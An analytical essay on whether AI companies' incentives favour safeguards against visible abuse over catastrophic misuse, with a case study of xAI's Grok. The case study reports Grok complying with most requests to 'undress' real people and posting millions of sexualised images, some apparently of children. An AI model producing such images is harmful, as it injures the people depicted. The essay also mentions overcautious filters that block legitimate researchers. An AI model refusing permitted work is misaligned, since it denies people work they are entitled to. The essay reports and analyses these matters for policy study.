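# Do commercial and reputational incentives steer AI safeguards toward visible everyday abuse?

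## The claim about visible abuse and the inoculation argument

Misuse of general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, varies widely in severity. Everyday abuse is frequent misuse with limited harm per case. It includes scams, hateful output, and cases such as a teenager using an image generator to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual picture and sharing it around the school. Catastrophic misuse is rare, deliberate use of AI that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. For example, a terrorist group might ask a language model for help with the laboratory steps of growing a dangerous virus.

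The harm from visible abuse is "limited" only in relative terms. A sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image or video of a real person) can do lasting damage to a child, and many small harms add up. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. That total mixes misuse with failures of product design and of the institutions that deployed the systems, and public reports may differ a good deal from what happened.

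Everyday abuse is also what embarrasses AI companies. A reporter can reproduce a racist chatbot answer in a minute and publish the screenshot, while reporters covering catastrophic misuse have so far had mostly warnings to write about. This difference raises the suspicion, called the visibility claim here, that companies defend against publicly embarrassing misuse more than its share of the total risk warrants. If the claim is right, it weakens the hopeful idea that small incidents prepare defenders for large ones.

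### How developers try to stop misuse

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse of a model. One safeguard, refusal training, changes the model itself. People or another AI system working from written principles rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they prefer. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. Users can sometimes get past this training with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should block.

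Classifiers are separate models that read prompts or outputs and block those in a forbidden category. The developer can tighten one without retraining the main model, but Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a filter on virology may hinder students and scientists who work on disease as well as a would-be bioterrorist.

In account monitoring, the company's staff and software check a customer's requests over days or weeks for patterns that don't show in any single message. The company can then ban the customer. A ban is the bluntest of these tools, and customers can easily dodge it by opening a new account or moving to another model.

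Classifiers, monitoring and bans depend on the developer running the model on servers it controls. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can no longer enforce these safeguards. The released model keeps its refusal training, but Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to the parameters can remove such safeguards cheaply.

### The inoculation argument

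The hopeful idea about small incidents borrows its logic from vaccination, in which a mild exposure prepares the body for a dangerous one. Applied to AI misuse, the inoculation argument is a chain of five links:

1. Minor misuse occurs.
2. Defenders notice it.
3. They invest in defences.
4. The defences generalise to attackers with graver aims.
5. Catastrophic misuse becomes harder.

Suppose a fraud ring uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. The company notices the pattern, hires investigators and builds software that connects suspicious accounts. Two years later, that software flags a group preparing to break into the controls of a power grid. In this case, defences built against everyday abuse also help against a more serious threat. But if the original scandal had been about nude images, the company might have built a filter that recognises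 nudity. Even an excellent filter of that kind would not stop someone from using the chatbot to make a virus, just as a measles vaccine does not protect against cholera.

The visibility claim directly challenges the third link. On this view, minor misuse happens and companies notice it, but they then spend money on whatever ends the embarrassment rather than where the danger is, and may stop spending once the headlines stop. The claim also weakens the fourth link indirectly, because nudity filters and training away slurs offer less that could generalise than a team of investigators would. Some of those defences might still carry over, but how far they do is an empirical question that arguments about incentives can't settle.

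The second step of the argument also has a smaller weakness. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and abuses, takes its cases from news reports. It therefore covers only incidents that made the news, and defenders who learn from such a catalogue learn mainly about abuse that was already visible.

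Even if the third link failed completely, there would still be some defense against catastrophic misuse. Companies may prepare for it for other reasons, for instance because their published frontier safety policies oblige them to test for it. But there would be no basis for hoping that handling ordinary abuse prepares them for it.

### Published arguments that come close

Several writers defend something near the inoculation argument, and each changes it at a point that matters.

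Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Society can make a harmful use harder or costlier to attempt (avoidance), make the attempt less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy). Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write targeted phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. Avoidance might mean hiding staff contact details, and defence might mean training staff to recognise such emails and restricting who can open sensitive files. Remedy might mean keeping false documents on the manufacturer's servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

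Adaptation proceeds in a cycle: identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the effect. Incident reports help identify risks, but so do pre-release tests and data on how people use deployed systems, so adaptation can begin before harm occurs. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. But noticing a risk does not automatically lead to investment in a response. Society took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues put refusal training, filtering and the removal of customers in a separate category, because these act on the model or on access to it. The visibility claim is about that category, so a society could adapt well even if every AI company cared only about its image.

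In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner describes a different source of warning, the first appearance of a dangerous ability in frontier models. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching a given level of ability gets cheaper fast, and within a few years a high-end home computer may do what once took a world-class computing cluster. Trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation indefinitely would therefore require ever more intrusive controls and work ever less well. Toner calls the time between the ability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They can lengthen it by slowing the spread somewhat or by forecasting the ability earlier.

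Toner's plan doesn't require any small attacks. The warning comes from trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and the preparations she sketches (screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, scaling up disease monitoring, helping infrastructure operators rework their security) would mostly happen outside AI companies. The plan could still work if companies' safeguards were badly skewed, provided that the companies test honestly for catastrophic abilities and somebody acts on the results. She acknowledges that it may fail if AI advances so quickly that the buffer is too short or several threats arrive together.

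Commentators disagree about how much time remains to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present stage of open-weight development as a narrow window in which societies can prepare while threats are still comparatively limited. After Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, some commentators argued that digital infrastructure would not be ready when an open-weight equivalent appeared. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* replies that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 came and went, and that restricting open models could itself weaken readiness. That record is weak reassurance, because the current worry is about abilities the earlier models lacked. But the reply does show that the pessimistic forecast depends heavily on the lag between closed and open models, which could change.

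Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of refusals. They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the harm depends on the attacker's wider plan, which the model has no access to. They conclude that refusal training is inherently brittle, though good for slowing casual offenders, and that the main defences belong downstream, such as email scanning, browser protections and checks on who buys the materials for a bioweapon. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They also hold that defences built over decades against human attackers will work against attackers who use AI. This claim about generalisation differs from the fourth link because it concerns old and new tools for the same kind of crime. It gives no reason to think that work on scams helps against pathogens.

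Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research came closest to making the inoculation argument. They observed that a society becomes resilient through practice, that severe disruptions offer few chances to practise, and that managing near-term harms is therefore a way to build know-how before greater risks arrive. But their example concerns a single field, in which dealing with current AI-enabled cyber threats prepares defenders for the next ones. They set separate priorities for child safety, cyber attack and biological weapons. They also thought that some prominent recent incidents were of a kind that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate, and that market incentives alone had been too weak to prevent them. So they accept that people can learn from small harms, but doubt that the lessons will necessarily be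 applied.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise pairs each measure with a risk, DNA screening with biological attack and media literacy with AI-generated content. It calls current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested.

### Who says companies chase embarrassment, and who says the reverse

The visibility claim appears more in online arguments than in research. Writers worried about extinction or mass death accuse AI labs of passing off brand safety, which means keeping a company's name away from offensive material, as real safety work. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *public facing censorship is safety theater* argues that calling the censorship of chatbot output "AI safety" damages the reputation of people who worry about existential risk. One commenter there found this very unconvincing, saying that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is old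 and much wider than any one company's filters. Others add that a company that wins public approval with the "safety" label has less reason to do the safety work. These are claims about motives from people with a stake in what "safety" means, and they establish little about how companies spend their money.

Some of the same debates also support the other side, through the inoculation argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that refusing to write an erotic story and refusing to describe how to make a plague probably rely on similar techniques, even if different teams do the work. The many users who try to break the rule on erotica therefore give developers an early, low-stakes warning that the protection is weak.

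Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) make a more careful claim in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study of which kinds of safety research companies have reason to pursue. Training on human feedback keeps chatbots from answering offensively, so it makes reputation-harming incidents less likely and pays for itself. Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, was too immature to help products already on sale and brought less reputational benefit. They did not conclude that reputation favours only trivial safeguards, since a large-scale accident or attack would also ruin a company's name.

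Other critics make the opposite complaint, that laboratories focus on speculative catastrophes and neglect people their products are harming now. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied safety and reliability papers from five large companies and six American universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and testing before release, while attention to problems such as bias in deployed systems had declined. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for this complaint when they argue that, if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, inequality and the erosion of social trust matter far more than speculative catastrophes.

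The two complaints conflict less than they seem to. Strauss and colleagues object that companies' occasional risk disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary, profitable use of the product. The visibility claim compares two kinds of malicious use. A company could overinvest in stopping deepfakes relative to bioweapons and still neglect an addictive chatbot. The evidence for the two complaints also overlaps. Training on human feedback counts as alignment work, so a paper on it can appear in one tally as neglect of present harm and in another as protection against rude output. Both camps blame commercial incentives, but they disagree about whether embarrassment leads a company to fix a problem or to stop studying it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid research that could hurt sales or attract regulation, which would give them a reason to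 keep quiet about a visible harm.

### What would have to be true

The visibility claim depends on each harm's "share of the total risk", which varies greatly with the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyday abuse causes 100,000 cases a year, each with one unit of harm, and that a catastrophic attack would cause 100 million units. If the yearly chance of such an attack is one in a hundred, its expected harm is a million units, ten times that of everyday abuse. If the chance is one in ten thousand, its expected harm is 10,000 units, a tenth of that of everyday abuse. Judged by expected harm alone, an even split of the safeguard budget would give catastrophe far too little in the first case and far too much in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can ground such probabilities, and published estimates do vary by orders of magnitude. Even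 if the risk were known, the right budget would also depend on how much harm an extra dollar prevents. The full visibility claim is therefore hard to prove, but it is easier to test as three narrower questions.

The incentives of AI companies could strongly favor safeguards against visible abuse, or the fear of a ruinous disaster could cancel this effect.

Safeguards need not follow those incentives. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risk was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, though they also expect that the companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

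A yes to both earlier questions would not show that catastrophic misuse is less well defended as a result, because defences built to prevent scandals might also work against it, or a small share of a very large budget might be enough. A jailbroken model that gives out pathogen instructions would not prove neglect either, since its developer may have worked seriously on a problem nobody has solved. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to try the same model on scams and sexual deepfakes and see whether those protections fail as easily.

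## What economic theory predicts companies will guard against

A profit-maximizing company buys a safeguard when it expects the safeguard to save more than it costs. Economists expect such a company to buy too few safeguards when much of the harm is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than the company and its customers. Nearly every kind of AI misuse hurts outsiders, so externalities alone don't explain why companies would focus on visible everyday abuse. The explanation also needs a reason why a company would bear more of the cost of everyday abuse than of a catastrophe.

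*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers several reasons. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products, and he recommends that lawmakers require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. He says his employer did not fund the research. His job is a greater concern for his recommendation than for his account of the problem, which comes mostly from older work on the economics of accidents. Still, an insurer has a reason to find gaps that insurance could fill.

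### Failures that customers notice

Trout sorts accidents by victim and by size. Product accidents hurt customers, and non-product accidents hurt third parties. Either kind can be small and frequent or rare, sudden and large. Trout counts an accident as large if it causes more than $100 million in damage.

Competition mostly corrects small, frequent product accidents, because avoiding them is part of product quality. Chatbots that present invented claims as fact annoy paying customers, and banks hesitate to use such chatbots in their core business. Whoever fixes the problem gains sales, so companies have a reason to work on it even if nobody sues.

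Customers cannot compare products on their risk of causing rare disasters. Suppose one chatbot has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to cause a disaster, and a rival has half that chance. In almost every year neither causes one, so their records look equally good. The safer chatbot therefore wins no extra customers for its lower risk, and it may reach the market later or refuse more harmless questions. Trout concludes that competition protects customers fairly well against frequent failures but does little about rare, uncertain ones.

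He is writing about accidents and excludes deliberate attacks because nobody can insure their own crimes. But a developer whose model helps a terrorist has not attacked anyone. It has failed to take precautions, much like a company that causes an accident, so most of the reasoning still applies. The difference is that an attacker can look for the weakest safeguard on the market, so a company that improves its own may only send the attacker to a competitor. The company still avoids the blame, but society gains less than one would estimate from the company's own figures.

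### What a company can lose

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Courts can't take more than the company has, so any harm beyond that amount costs the owners nothing, and liability deters less than it should. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the bias that the visibility claim describes. Everyday abuse of a company's chatbot costs society $200 million a year, of which the company bears $150 million through lost customers, lawsuits and staff time. Misuse also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so society's expected loss from catastrophe is $1 billion a year. The company's expected loss from catastrophe is *p* × min(*H*, *V*), where *p* is the yearly chance, *H* the harm and *V* the value of the company.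 For a company worth $100 billion, this is $100 million a year.

The company can now buy a safeguard against either risk. Each safeguard costs $60 million a year and halves the risk it deals with.

| Risk | Society's expected yearly loss | Company's expected yearly loss | Company's yearly saving | Does the $60m safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday abuse | $200m | $150m | $75m | Yes |
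| Catastrophe, company worth $100bn | $1bn | $100m | $50m | No |
| Catastrophe, company worth $200bn | $1bn | $200m | $100m | Yes |
| Catastrophe, company worth $1tn | $1bn | $1bn | $500m | Yes |

The $100 billion company stops half the everyday abuse, which saves society $100 million a year, and turns down a safeguard that would have saved society $500 million. This can happen even if nobody at the company cares about headlines. But the result depends heavily on the company's size, because a company worth more than $120 billion buys both safeguards.

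The leading AI companies are now far above that line. When Trout wrote, OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic about $60 billion. He asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could do so easily, but many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if investors were still willing to provide it.

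Those figures are out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI reportedly raised money at a $1.25 trillion valuation the same month, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Companies this large have as much to lose as the hypothetical catastrophe would cost society, which closes the gap between the two losses.

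Trout had already concluded from the smaller figures that judgment-proofness was not the main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI very differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but the growth in valuations since then supports it.

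High valuations are less reassuring than the last row of the table suggests. A valuation is mostly a forecast of profits, so little of it would be left to pay victims after a disaster. This hardly weakens deterrence, since the owners lose the value either way, but they lose it only if courts or the public blame their company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. If a trillion-dollar company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, its expected cost falls back to $100 million a year and the safeguard no longer pays. The same happens if its managers put the yearly chance of disaster at one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand.

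The cap would also matter again in a worse catastrophe. If the damage were $10 trillion, a $1 trillion company would still buy the $60 million safeguard, but it would refuse one that cost $600 million, even though society would gain $5 billion a year from it. So judgment-proofness no longer explains why a leading developer would skip cheap protections, though it may still explain a reluctance to pay for very expensive ones.

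### The race for market share

Trout puts more weight on competition. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected a huge market with a few winners. Many leaders of these companies also believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, may decide the future of humanity. A safeguard that takes months to build costs a company money and may also reduce its chance of winning.

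Delaying a release to add a safeguard can easily cost a company more than the safeguard gains it. In the last row of the table, the trillion-dollar company gains $440 million a year from the safeguard after paying for it. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, or about $220 million a day. If a delay cost a company of that size two days of revenue, it would wipe out the gain. This comparison is rough, since revenue isn't profit and most customers would keep using the old model in the meantime. But a company could still skip a safeguard that would pay for itself if not for the delay. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

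This pressure also applies to safeguards against everyday abuse, but a company can often fix those after launch. When users complain about a slur or a nude image, the company can adjust the filter. A safeguard against a catastrophic attack has to work the first time, so the company has to build and test it before release, when delay costs the most.

Lack of money makes the effect stronger. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can go bankrupt from either poor profits or the cost of an accident. If poor profits are the greater danger, the company takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because every dollar spent on precaution brings bankruptcy closer. If accidents are the greater danger, it may take more care than is efficient. In 2025 Trout placed most AI startups in the first group, since they were losing large sums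 and depended on fast growth to keep their investors. That description may still fit smaller developers, but it fits Anthropic less well now. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier.

### Research that rivals can copy

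Safety research costs a lot up front, and other companies can use much of the knowledge it produces. Trout therefore expects each developer to do too little of it and to hope that others will do more. The problem should be worst for exploratory work, such as finding ways to build AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe. He contrasts this with training on human feedback, which companies have put a lot of work into gradually improving. The contrast fits the claim that incentives favor safeguards against visible abuse quite well, since that training also reduces offensive output.

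Spillovers explain less about the safeguards a company runs on its own products. A classifier that blocks questions about growing pathogens protects one company's model, so competitors gain little from it. The theory therefore predicts little research on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a company will switch on a classifier it already has.

### Probabilities that people round down

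Even a company with the right incentives can misjudge the odds. Availability bias is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A manager who reads complaints about deepfakes every week, and has never seen an AI-assisted epidemic, will probably overrate the danger of deepfakes relative to that of an epidemic. Trout adds that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and that startup founders are famously overconfident. Companies soon correct such mistakes when failures are frequent, but they may not correct a mistake about a rare disaster until it happens. He also expects that the company that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

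Managers' short tenures have the same effect. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, a manager who skips the safeguard and leaves after five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong.

It is hard to say how far availability bias applies to AI developers. Most of the research concerns consumers who buy insurance, though Trout cites work that finds similar habits in company managers. Vivid images also come to mind easily, and some AI companies talk about catastrophe constantly. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) describes a prospectus that warned investors of existential risks to humanity. People who discuss engineered plagues at work can picture one without having seen it, so the bias might make them overrate catastrophe. Managers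 at a company where nobody talks about such things would underrate it.

Trout relies on news reports of hurried safety tests and a survey of machine-learning researchers for direct evidence that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks. This evidence suggests neglect but doesn't show which of his mechanisms is responsible.

### Most victims of everyday abuse are not customers

Much everyday abuse harms people who aren't customers, so it falls outside the contrast drawn so far between frequent harm that customers notice and rare harm that they don't. The person shown in a sexual deepfake, or the pensioner who loses his savings to an AI-written message, has usually bought nothing from the company that made the tool. In Trout's scheme, these are frequent harms to third parties, like his example of an industrial site that regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. He thinks liability matters much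 more for such harms because the market does so little to prevent them.

Bengio and colleagues treat the use of AI to create sexual images of someone without consent as a typical market failure, because the victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. More generally, they expect companies to have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. Two of these three conditions describe much everyday abuse, and catastrophe as such is not among them.

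This problem doesn't arise in the worked example because it assumes that the company bears $150 million of the $200 million. The safeguard against everyday abuse is worth buying only if the company bears at least $120 million. If it bears only $50 million, which seems quite possible where the victims are strangers, the safeguard saves it $25 million, less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it even though the abuse is frequent.

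Publicity can make harm to strangers costly for a company, because customers, advertisers and politicians react to what they read. But somebody first has to see the harm and connect it with a particular product. The four kinds of misuse below differ a lot in how easily people can do that. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Misuse | Who suffers | Visibility | Traceable to one developer? | Effort the theory predicts |
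|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive output | Users and the groups it insults | High, since a screenshot is enough | Usually, as the product's name is on the screen | Strong |
| Sexual deepfakes | The person shown, rarely a customer | High in some cases, though many victims stay silent | Sometimes, but rarely if the image came from an open-weight model | Uneven |
| Scams | The person defrauded, rarely a customer | Losses are common, but the part AI played seldom shows | Seldom, as a message doesn't reveal which model wrote it | Weak |
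| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly millions of outsiders | None before an attack, extreme afterwards | Uncertain, as an attacker may combine several models with ordinary sources | Depends on the company's value, beliefs and fear of regulation |

Offensive output fits the visibility claim best, and it probably does the least harm of the four. Scams fit it worst because, although they are among the most everyday abuses, a company has little reason to fear being blamed for a particular fraud. Poor data makes scams easier to ignore. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of AI-assisted fraud and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic evidence on how common and severe they are is limited.

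The theory therefore predicts that companies guard against harm that people can see and blame on them. This is narrower than the claim that companies put preventing everyday abuse ahead of preventing catastrophe. If the prediction is right, safeguards against scams should be clearly weaker than safeguards against slurs. If safeguards against bioweapons turn out to be stronger than those against scams, companies must have a reason besides avoiding embarrassment for guarding against bioweapons.

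A safeguard also costs a company the business it drives away, and on this count catastrophic misuse is cheaper to refuse than visible everyday abuse. Some people pay for a chatbot or an image generator because it makes sexual material, and a company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising gains from every hour they spend on it. The company may then tolerate visible abuse until the scandal costs more than these users bring in. The most obvious possible example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which people used to make sexual images of real women. Hardly anybody pays for help with a bioweapon, so refusing such requests loses few sales, apart from those to biologists whom an overcautious filter blocks by mistake.

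### Why a company might guard against catastrophe anyway

A company's leaders may care about safety regardless of profit. WGCU recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. After the share sale they keep just over half of the shareholder votes, according to Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, so outside investors can't outvote them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose besides profit, and Anthropic (2026) describes its mission as developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its leaders can therefore fund safeguards that don't pay for themselves, but they aren't obliged to. Sincere concern can also make them hurry. If they think that whoever wins the race will shape the future, and that their competitors are less careful, they have a moral reason as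 well as a commercial one to get there first. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* reports that the prospectus warned both that faster competitors could gain an edge and that AI could outpace the company's safety measures. Those warnings fairly describe the conflict between speed and safety, though companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Employees have some power too. Trout points out that much of an AI startup's value lies in its staff, and that California law lets them leave for a competitor. A company that researchers consider reckless could therefore lose people and find it harder to recruit. But when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees sided with him and threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Nothing in that episode suggests that staff would reliably side with caution.

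Even a company indifferent to the harm itself has a reason to guard against catastrophe, because a mass-casualty attack would probably bring far harsher regulation than any deepfake scandal. Investors already react to the prospect of milder rules. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* attributes part of the recent fall in AI shares to expectations of greater oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Embarrassment alone does not easily explain this decision, because no AI-assisted biological attack had prompted it.

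Governments can weaken this motive as well. Goel reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring political backlash. If officials come to see the industry as vital to the economy or national security, they may also rescue it after a disaster, which leaves owners with less to lose. Trout observes that a rescue and a crackdown are partly incompatible, so a company can't expect both in full.

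A catastrophe at one developer would also damage the others. Trout compares this with American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which hurt its profits and slowed its expansion. The operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. The institute inspects plants, grades them and recommends changes, relying mostly on peer pressure. It later became tied to the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. Operators must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and its inspections affect what they pay. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of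 self-regulation that worked partly because the government could always step in.

The parallel is only partly encouraging. Nuclear plant operators had good reason to monitor each other after 1975, when Congress made them share the cost of any very large accident, payable after the event. Yet they built no effective system of mutual supervision until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A shared reputation can also encourage companies to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

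AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. They also face a harder problem than the nuclear operators did. Those operators were mostly regional utilities that seldom competed for the same customers, so a utility that shut down a plant for repairs did not lose its market to a rival. An AI developer that pauses to strengthen its safeguards may lose its market to a rival, while every competitor shares in the better reputation that its caution brings.

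## How companies responded to misuse that made headlines

Few products have made abuse as visible as Grok did in the winter of 2025–26. The chatbot has a public account on X, the social network that Elon Musk's xAI owns. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under its own name. xAI restricted such requests only in January 2026, after several governments had stepped in. The delay is evidence against the idea that companies act early to prevent harm that people can see and blame on them.

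### What xAI gained from a permissive chatbot

In the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin link the lax rules to a drive for more users. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and from May 2025 Musk pressed staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that Grok would not learn to make it, but had changed the rule by that summer. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

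Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's usual check for child abuse material compares pictures with a database of known illegal images, which has no match for a newly generated picture.

Much of this account comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's questions. But the Post also obtained documents, including instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion chatbot, to keep users emotionally hooked, and a waiver for staff to accept work with disturbing sexual content.

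A June 2025 post about Grok's abusive edits of real women's photographs drew more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Two months later, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website (AI Forensics, *AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). So this publicity was not enough to make xAI change course, perhaps because the company was selling Grok partly on its edginess.

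The scandal may have helped the business at first. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January without mentioning the images (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Musk was also promoting a new Grok model, so nobody can tell how many of the new users came for the images.

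### From the editing feature to the restrictions

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues reported in the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

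Musk laughed off the trend at first. On 3 January he shifted the blame to users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on the day of the deadline, though Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January.

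According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the company presented the paid limit as a way to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that had been collecting Grok's output, objected that X had monetised the restriction and left the capability in place. Verified users made 22% of the images in its data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit probably had some protective value, because a payment record makes an abuser easier to identify, but it also made the feature a reason to subscribe.

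Governments did not accept it as a solution. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also blocked Grok on X from generating such images, but only where they were illegal.

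xAI therefore took 16 days from the launch of the feature to a rule against its most notorious use. That is fast for a large company, but it is slow if one starts the clock with the complaints of June 2025. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* credits regulators with forcing the change, and the geography of the new rule supports this. A picture made in Texas embarrasses the company just as much as one made in London. A company worried mainly about its image would have switched the feature off everywhere, but xAI tied part of the block to local law. The Philippines, which had also banned Grok, said on 21 January that it was lifting the ban because xAI had agreed to modify the tool for the local market, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

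Publicity still mattered because regulators learned of the abuse from it. Ofcom said it had acted on "deeply concerning reports". AI Forensics published its first analysis on the day Ofcom contacted X.

### How many images Grok made

The best-known figure is an estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

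| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share | Scaled to 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images that probably show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

If the sample was random, chance could shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, so it is much less precise. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated face adds error that is hard to measure.

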